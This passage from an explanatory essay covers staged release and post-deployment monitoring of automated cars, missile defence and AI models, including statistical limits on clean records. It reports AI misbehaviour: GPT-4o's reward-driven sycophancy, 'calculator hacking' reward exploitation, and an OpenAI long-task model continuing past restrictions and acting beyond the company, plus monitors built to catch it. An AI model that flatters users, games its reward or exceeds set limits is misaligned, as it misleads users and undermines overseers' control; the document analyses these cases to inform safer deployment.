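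Production was also hard to stop. After the second failure, the agency halted deliveries of the new kill vehicle but let the contractor continue work on parts not involved in the failure, to keep the production line moving. When a different interceptor failed a test, GAO recommended reporting the cause before committing to buy more, but the department refused to tie its purchases to that report.

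The department accepted these risks because it wanted to meet an urgent need, field systems before their technology became obsolete, and keep suppliers and skilled workers busy. GAO reported in 2003 that at least 25 countries had, or were acquiring, missiles able to carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The defence secretary described the first version as "a very preliminary, modest capability", and officials did not claim that it would be complete. GAO accepts that some overlap is understandable and that the approach put a limited defence in place quickly.

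The strength of this argument depends on the shield's chance of stopping an attack, which nobody knew. The yearly value of a missile shield is roughly the chance of an attack, times the damage it would do, times the chance of stopping it. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year and the damage would be $2 trillion. A shield that stops half of all attacks is then worth $1 billion a year, while one that stops a twentieth is worth $100 million. The agency could not say which of these its shield was closer to. Supporters could reply that an enemy didn't know either and might have been deterred. But a president who overrates the shield might take risks he would otherwise avoid, and a successful test would also have helped deter an enemy.

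### Who bears the cost

The calculations so far add up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who choose the release date usually face only some of them. The assistant discussed earlier, whose failures do $5,000 of harm, loses $3 a use overall. Its developer might charge 50 cents a use and, because few victims make a claim, pay an average of $50 in compensation per failure.

| Per use, at one failure per 1,000 | Gain or loss |
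|---|---|
| Developer: 50-cent fee minus 5 cents in compensation | +$0.45 |
| User: $2 benefit minus the fee | +$1.50 |
| Other people: $5 of harm minus compensation | −$4.95 |
| Everyone together | −$3.00 |

The developer and the user would both choose to release now. The people who bear nearly all the harm have no say in the decision, and the developer would see a profitable product with satisfied customers.

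If the harm fell on the users instead, the developer could at least ask for their consent. That consent would mean little unless they knew the product was immature and could refuse it without losing something they need. Someone who buys an early automated car may meet these conditions, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it does not. A soldier ordered to use a new AI model can't refuse it either.

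Releasing automated cars early could save many people and still kill some who would have survived if the regulator had waited. Because those people never agreed to the exchange, the total number of lives saved is not enough to settle the decision. But people killed by human drivers during a delay did not agree either, so the lack of consent doesn't automatically favour waiting. It is a reason to give both groups a voice in the decision, through a regulator or legislature.

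Consent through representatives depends on what the representatives know. Congress approved the money for the missile retrofits on behalf of the taxpayers who paid for them and the people the system was meant to protect, who bore the risk that it would not work. Yet GAO found in 2006 that the agency's director could decide whether a cost change was significant enough to report to Congress, and in 2012 GAO still described limited transparency about costs and effectiveness.

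Claimants at the benefits office are in a weaker position than most customers because they can't go to another office. The assistant saves the office time, but claimants bear the harm when a letter gives the wrong deadline. The office could tell claimants that it is trying out an assistant and let them ask for a letter written by a clerk. It could also look for its own errors and pay for the losses they cause without waiting for complaints. Each wrong letter would then cost the office about as much as it cost the claimant, which would give managers a reason to delay the release when the failure rate is too high.

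## Widening access in steps, and what a clean record proves

The benefits office can limit harm to claimants by introducing its assistant in stages, starting with only some of their letters. Each stage also produces evidence, but it is easy to overestimate what a few trouble-free weeks prove.

### The usual steps

Developers often begin in shadow mode. Clerks would write their replies as usual while the assistant drafted its own, and specialists would compare the two. The comparison would show how well the assistant handles this month's post, but not how clerks would treat its drafts, because clerks never see them. No claimant would receive a bad letter because of the assistant, and the office could end the trial by switching it off.

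Next, the developer's own staff use the system for practical work. They report faults quickly and can describe exactly what they did, but they know the product too well to show how a beginner would misunderstand it. The developer can withdraw the system within minutes but can't undo what the system has already done, such as deleting a colleague's files.

Vetted partners are outside organisations that the developer has checked. They use the system for work that the staff never do, and they will complain if a filter blocks legitimate requests. Their good behaviour is weak evidence of how criminals would use the system, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. To reverse this step, the developer closes a few accounts and phones the people affected, some of whom may already have built software around the system.

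The developer then gives the new version to a small share of ordinary users, perhaps 1 percent, and leaves the rest on the old one. If the developer picks these users at random, they should resemble everyone else, and a clear difference in failures between the two groups is probably due to the new version. Using volunteers makes the comparison less reliable. The developer can move users back if it has kept the old version running and that version can still read their data.

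Opening the system to everyone brings in the rarest requests and the most determined attackers. It also reveals effects of scale, such as thousands of people acting on the same bad advice on the same day. A developer can't undo this step if it involves publishing the weights. If the model is hosted, the developer can still roll it back, but that disrupts everyone who depends on it.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, takes similar steps. In July 2026 it was preparing to remove the specialist from behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees as passengers at first. In Houston it began carrying people from an interest list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 of them had ridden. When Waymo fits its system to a new model of car, it returns to the earlier step of having a specialist behind the wheel.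 People on an interest list may be unusually fond of new technology, but this matters less for a taxi than for a chatbot, because the taxi also encounters pedestrians and other drivers who did not choose to take part.

### The rule of three

Suppose the twelve clerks have produced 3,000 drafts with one version of the assistant, and none contained another claimant's details. Let p be the true chance of such a leak in any one draft. If the drafts are independent, the chance of n clean drafts in a row is

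(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By the usual 95 percent standard, the office rules out any p that would have produced such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is therefore the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

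p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean drafts, the office can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below about one in 1,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would still produce 300 leaks in the next 300,000 drafts. The ministry's 3,000 clerks would produce that many drafts in two and a half working days, while twelve clerks take just over six days to produce 3,000.

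The figure of 300 leaks is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. The office can't tell from the clean run whether the assistant is harmless or fairly bad. An assistant that leaks once in 5,000 drafts would get through 3,000 without a leak 55 percent of the time, and would then leak about 60 times in the next 300,000. If the office finds one leak, the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 4.7/n, and a second leak raises it to 6.3/n.

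### How large the next stage should be

If the next stage contains m uses, the ceiling on its expected failures is

m × 3/n = 3 × (m/n).

The upper limit on expected failures in a stage depends only on the stage's size relative to the clean record behind it. A stage ten times as large as the record can have up to 30 expected failures, and one a hundred times as large can have up to 300, whether the record consists of 3,000 uses or three million.

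A developer can also start from the number of failures it would tolerate and work out how large the next stage can be. If the office could accept at most three expected leaks, the next stage should contain no more drafts than all the clean ones so far. The total would then double with each stage, and the office would need seven stages to get from 3,000 drafts past 300,000. For a trivial fault, such as a clumsy sentence, it might accept 300 failures and expand to 300,000 drafts in a single stage.

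These ceilings assume that the office completes the stage whatever happens. If it noticed every leak immediately, it could stop after the first. The harm therefore depends on how many drafts the clerks produce between a failure and its discovery. A claimant may not find out for six weeks that a letter gave her the wrong deadline. In those 30 working days, twelve clerks produce 14,400 drafts and 3,000 clerks produce 3.6 million. A stage should last at least as long as it usually takes to discover serious failures, even if the office could collect enough drafts in an afternoon.

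### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to automated cars. Crashes on US roads in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

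That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate such a fatality rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to draw a useful conclusion about the injury rate.

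Ten years later, Waymo reports having driven 271.3 million miles with passengers and without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. Those miles were not necessarily free of fatalities, since Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts deaths and serious injuries together. It had 95 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Three crashes are compatible with a true average of up to about eight, still far below 58, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

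But even if nobody had died in those 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate in 2013.

A clean record in a single city can mean little on its own. For example, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its five areas.

| Area | Miles without a driver | Upper limit from the rule of three, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
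|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there. An equally clean record in Atlanta could still come from cars that are less safe than human drivers, though the results elsewhere make that unlikely.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it based them on crashes that a federal order requires it to report, and outsiders can download the data. Human drivers' serious crashes may also be underreported, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. The comparison leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow. Before releasing a new configuration, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough by using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than this record.

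### When old evidence stops applying

The rule of three works only if later uses come from the same pool as the earlier ones. Suppose the assistant mixes up claimants who share an address, and the pilot included no letters from care homes, where dozens of people share one. If 1 percent of the ministry's letters come from care homes, and the assistant leaks a neighbour's details in a fifth of those, the next 300,000 drafts would contain about 600 leaks, twice the supposed ceiling. A random sample of all letters would have been much more informative than letters from an office that volunteered.

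Failures may also come in clusters. Perhaps the assistant leaks only when a clerk keeps several files open at once, which some clerks do all day and others never do. The office has then tested twelve clerks' habits rather than 3,000 independent drafts. With a sample of twelve, up to 22 percent of the ministry's 3,000 clerks, or about 660, could have the habit that causes leaks. Failures can cluster in time too. If benefit rules change every April, a clean record from October is no evidence of how the assistant handles the change.

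Each update makes part of the record stale. If the supplier replaced the model after the first 2,000 drafts, only the last 1,000 are evidence about the version the office is using. The limit rises from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, and the ceiling for the next 300,000 drafts rises from 300 to 900. The update may well have made the assistant safer, and reliability growth depends on such changes, but the office needs new evidence to show that it did.

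The count of failures must also be accurate. If clerks notice only 60 percent of leaks, 3,000 drafts without a reported leak provide only as much evidence as 1,800 properly checked drafts, and the ceiling rises from 300 to 500. If nobody can recognise a particular failure, a larger sample will not help.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each test came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a request it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test request, which they call the request's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each word. Otherwise, they send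 the same request many times and count the harmful answers.

The more requests people make, the riskier the riskiest one is likely to be. Let q be the elicitation probability of the riskiest request among n. Jones and colleagues found that −ln q often falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln q by roughly the same fraction. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release. In the invented example below, the fraction is two-thirds. The developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

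| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The developer would probably see no harmful answers if it sent each of its 1,000 test requests once. But according to the forecast, someone making 100,000 requests could find one that produces a harmful answer after about 60 tries.

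Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide: with a forecast of 1 in 60, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence. In one set of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

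The method accounts for scale but not for unfamiliar users. In the experiments, the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and the later set was at most about a thousand times larger. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past usage or a small beta test and updating the forecasts after release.

OpenAI has tried to make the sample more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate in real use, then check the forecast after release. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases.

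The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Where OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts also gave a prediction, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual tests 54 percent. But its forecasts of GPT-5.4's exact rates were no more accurate overall than the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

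Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the training reward first seen in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated tools and settings and the real ones. Had those matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that changes in what users asked mattered less than one might fear, at least between two successive ChatGPT models. The study left out business customers, programmers who use the API, and conversations with attached files, so it doesn't show what happens when a model reaches a new kind of user.

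The rule of three also limits what a simulation of this kind can show. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new misbehaviour at rates down to about 0.003 percent, the limit that 100,000 clean replies would support. At that rate, a billion replies would contain 30,000 failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how rarely a safe model would produce harmful answers by building an unsafe variant that produces them often enough to study. The method needs access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognise a harmful answer.

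*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and to estimate how often ordinary prompts would do the same, without access to the model's internals. Both methods still require someone to decide which prompts count as ordinary.

### GPT-2 and Cruise

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the model for fear of misuse. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration, later released a partial version, and released the full model months after that. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as disproportionate to the model's apparent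 power. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in the release, objected that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, just as its current philosophy of iterative deployment recommends.

OpenAI had to choose the steps before it knew how weak GPT-2 was, so they were not necessarily a mistake, even though the fears about the model now seem excessive. But the steps could produce only limited evidence, because once people had copies of a version, OpenAI could not count how often they used it or see most of what they did with it. It therefore had neither the n for the rule of three nor a reliable count of failures. It could pause before releasing the next version, but it could not recall the last one.

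California uses permits to widen access to driverless cars in steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

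On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the department had in effect moved it back two steps.

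Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, and it was dangerous here only because someone was under the car. A fleet could drive a very long way without encountering that situation. The department's second complaint matters at least as much for staged access, because a regulator can't decide whether to widen or narrow access if it can't rely on the operator's account of a failure.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

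On 26 June 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which is called Sol. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who was taking part. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. A panellist on an IBM podcast put the number of partners at roughly 20 organisations, most of them undisclosed. The Next Web (2026) reported that no American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

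Officials were worried about what Sol could do in cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack. OpenAI had added filters that could pause a risky answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

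The preview was partly meant to test whether legitimate users could still do their work with these filters in place. Vetted partners are well suited to that test because they notice when a filter blocks them, but they provide little evidence about whether the filters stop criminals. The 20 organisations were not a random sample of customers, and even if they had been, their good behaviour would be consistent with 14 percent of customers misusing the model. For evidence about attackers, OpenAI relied on expert testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for ways around the safeguards.

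The preview lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests and the administration then gave OpenAI a green light for a public launch on 9 July. A White House official disputed this, saying companies alone decide when to release a model and that no permission "is required or granted".

The official was relying on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to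 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A rejected May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14.

OpenAI therefore held its preview before the framework was due. Its consent may also have been less free than "voluntary" implies. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic then disabled them for everyone. OpenAI agreed to its own limits two weeks later.

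OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders of computer systems. A short head start for selected defenders could still be useful if they found and fixed weaknesses before attackers got the model. The delay harms defenders who are not on the list, such as a small hospital or a foreign bank, and the harm grows every week.

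Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Roytburg and Nolan report a related criticism, that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials favour some companies over others. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. The lack of clear rules seems the more serious objection. Someone has to go first in any staged release, but the government could publish the criteria for joining the list, give reasons for refusals and set a date for the restriction to end unless testers find a specific problem.

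Chris Hay, an IBM engineer on the same podcast, would rather put everything "out in the wild" so that everybody can discover the true problems and developers can fix them. More users would find more problems, but whether developers could fix them soon enough depends on how quickly a user's report reaches someone who can act on it.

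## How feedback from users leads to a fix

Suppose a benefit rule changes, and the assistant drafts a letter giving a claimant 30 days to appeal when the new limit is 14. The clerk misses the error and posts the letter. Before the supplier can fix the fault, someone has to notice that the deadline is wrong, realise that the assistant wrote it, and report it. The supplier then has to recognise that several reports describe the same fault, find the cause, change the assistant and check that the change worked. If any of these steps fails, the assistant keeps giving the wrong deadline.

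### How 1,000 failures become five reports

The supplier never hears of many failures. A claimant who never tries to appeal won't learn that the date was wrong. Another may assume that she misread the letter, or that the clerk made the mistake. A third may know what happened but have no time to complain. The shares below are invented.

| Step | Share that gets this far from the previous step | Failures left |
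|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices it | 50% | 500 |
| That person links it to the assistant | 50% | 250 |
| That person reports it | 2% | 5 |

If only 1 percent of people notice the failure, the expected number of reports is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

The office would then have about a 90 percent chance of receiving no reports, and it would take 50,000 failures to produce five.

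Because the shares multiply, the office gains most by raising the smallest one. A button that makes reporting easier and raises the last share from 2 to 20 percent would increase reports from five to 50, while getting everyone to notice the failure would increase them only to ten. But if only 1 percent notice the failure, the same button would yield only one report, and the office would do better to look for the errors itself.

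Reports also give a misleading impression of which faults matter. Suppose the assistant sometimes uses a clumsy greeting, and everyone who sees it notices it and blames the assistant. If 2 percent of them report it, 1,000 clumsy greetings produce 20 reports, 200 times as many as 1,000 wrong deadlines, which hardly anyone notices. A supplier that fixed the most reported fault first would fix the greeting before the deadlines.

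### Recognising a pattern and finding its cause

Even five reports are easy to overlook. If the office usually gets 200 complaints a month about the assistant, the number will typically vary by about 14 from chance alone, so five more will not stand out. But if staff sort complaints by subject and usually get one a month about deadlines, six in a month would be a clear warning, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in 1,000 months.

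Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but the company found it hard to tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Willison's blog post about the bugs, *Anthropic*, quotes two further explanations from the company. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, which protects users but makes faults harder to reproduce.

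Overlapping faults are even harder to separate. In 2026 users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company made three unrelated product changes in March and April, each affecting different users at different times. Users therefore described very different symptoms. The model's weights had not changed, so engineers who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company resolved all three problems by 20 April.

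A company that builds on somebody else's model, as the benefits office does, may be unable to find the cause. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where manufacturers often use third-party models and errors are difficult to attribute to the device itself.

### What each channel detects

A developer can look for problems without waiting for complaints by logging how people use the system, having software scan conversations for signs of trouble, or giving two versions to comparable groups of users and comparing the results (an A/B test). Some developers pay outsiders who find and report faults (a bug bounty). Incident databases collect reports of harm from many developers' systems.

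| Channel | What it detects well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Replies that users dislike | Pleasant replies that are wrong or harmful |
| Complaints | Harm that people notice and blame on the system | Errors that nobody discovers |
| Usage logs | Changes in behaviour, such as users repeating a request | What happens after the user leaves |
| Automated monitoring | Known kinds of failure, often within minutes | Failures that nobody has taught it to recognise |
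| A/B tests | Differences in whatever the developer measures | Rare failures, and faults that both versions share |
| Bug bounties | Weaknesses that skilled people can find deliberately | Ordinary mistakes that nobody is looking for |
| Incident databases | Serious harms that recur across companies | Unpublicised harms and near misses |

A/B tests are weaker evidence about rare failures than their precision suggests. Suppose a new version fails in one of every 5,000 conversations and the old version never fails this way. With 10,000 conversations on each version, the developer should expect two failures on the new one and none on the old. But if the two versions were equally faulty and produced two failures in total, both would occur on the new version a quarter of the time.

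The channels work best when one makes up for another's weakness. If a complaint reveals one wrong deadline, an engineer can search the logs for similar letters, then write an automatic check that compares every deadline with the current rules. The office would no longer depend on claimants to find wrong deadlines, but it would still need complaints, audits or outside testers to find unfamiliar errors. NIST, the US standards agency, considers monitoring after deployment crucial because AI systems can behave unpredictably. It held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 to identify the obstacles, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes them.

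### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

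User feedback helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several reward signals, such as correctness and helpfulness, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

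Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Which reply gets the higher total depends on the weight given to each signal.

| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% main signal, 10% ratings | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 60% main signal, 40% ratings | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Switching from the first set of weights to the second makes training favour flattery instead of honesty, even though neither signal's score for either reply changes.

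OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used for deployment decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

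The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the model to earn better ratings and then treated good ratings as evidence that the training had worked. A flattered user might sincerely approve of a reply that led to a bad decision. Adding users to the test would have measured their preferences more precisely without revealing the problem. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were not judging the model by whether it had pleased them.

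The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced by usage data, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

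That is fast for such a large service. OpenAI could move quickly because the fault was common and visible in individual replies, and because it still had the previous version to return to. It could also act before it understood the cause, and its explanation on 2 May was still an "early assessment". A fault that appeared in one conversation in a million would have been much harder to recognise in a weekend.

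OpenAI afterwards said it would let problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability block a release, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Letting testers' impressions block a release will sometimes delay a harmless update, but a brief delay does much less harm than releasing a harmful update to hundreds of millions of people.

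### A model built for long tasks

In 2026 OpenAI found a different kind of fault while its own staff were using a model. The only source for this case is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), and the company has an interest in showing that its approach works.

OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to one of its general-purpose models, which could work by itself for very long periods. The model sometimes continued past restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour. Its controls on individual actions were also inadequate, because every step in a series could look acceptable even when the series led to a result that nobody would have approved.

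OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new evaluations. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. Users got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

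This is reasonable evidence that limited use can reveal a problem that tests have missed, but the evidence that the fix works is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report how many incidents there were or what share of them the safeguards caught, and it judged the incidents' severity itself. The recreated situations were ones it already knew about, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in them. The results therefore suggest that the known failures are less likely to recur, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

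Staff can be a much better source of reports than the public. Suppose staff notice 90 percent of the failures in their own use, link 90 percent of those to the model, and report 80 percent of the ones they link. Ten failures would then produce about six reports, which is more than the 1,000 public failures produced in the earlier example. Staff use still poses risks to outsiders. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model's action had effects outside the company before staff could reverse it.

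### A fix is a new release

Fixing one fault may introduce another. Suppose the nationwide benefits assistant gives a wrong deadline in one of every 5,000 drafts, or 24 times a day. The supplier's fix corrects the deadlines but causes one of every 2,000 drafts, or 60 a day, to leave out a payment that some claimants are entitled to. Claimants rarely notice the omission if nobody has told them about the payment.

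| Over 50 working days | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,200 wrong deadlines | 3,000 missing payments |
| Share noticed | 50% | 1% |
| Expected reports | 6 | 0.3 |

The number of failures has more than doubled, but reports have nearly stopped, so the supplier might conclude that the fix succeeded. To avoid this mistake, the office needs to treat the fixed assistant as a new version and test it again before release. But repeating every test for every small correction would leave known faults in place for longer.

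The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for this problem in medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes. Since 2022 the law has also let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a final version from December 2024. Its recommendations are not binding, and plans are optional.

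A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Assessing them together is useful because changes that are harmless separately may do damage in combination, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

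Before releasing a change, a manufacturer checks whether the plan includes the change and whether it has followed the plan's methods and met its pass marks. If so, it records the change and releases it. If not, it has to determine whether the change needs a new submission, which it usually does. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version, gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers in images. The plan allows retraining to make the software faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer can therefore release a retrained version that is 20 percent faster and equally accurate. Using the software with a different dose of the imaging drug requires a new submission, because the plan did not include that change.

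The manufacturer of Fibresolve has published the results of an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and result on a breathing test. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

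| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required the manufacturer to rule out a drop of more than ten percentage points in either figure. Version 2 passed easily, but the intervals include zero, so the study does not show that it is better. Ten points is a generous margin when the original version finds only 41 percent of cases. The plan requires every new version to be compared with the one that the FDA originally authorised. If each had to match only the version before it, several small declines could add up to a large one. The manufacturer also kept version 1 for patients with no breathing-test result (29 of the 300).

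Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. The researchers did not identify what discouraged other manufacturers from using them.

The plans are also limited to changes that the manufacturer can anticipate, such as routine retraining. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a similar proposal in the European Union, notes that developers of innovative AI devices often can't predict the changes they will need. User reports are most valuable when they reveal an unexpected fault, but the fix for such a fault is the least likely to be in the plan, so it will often require a new review.

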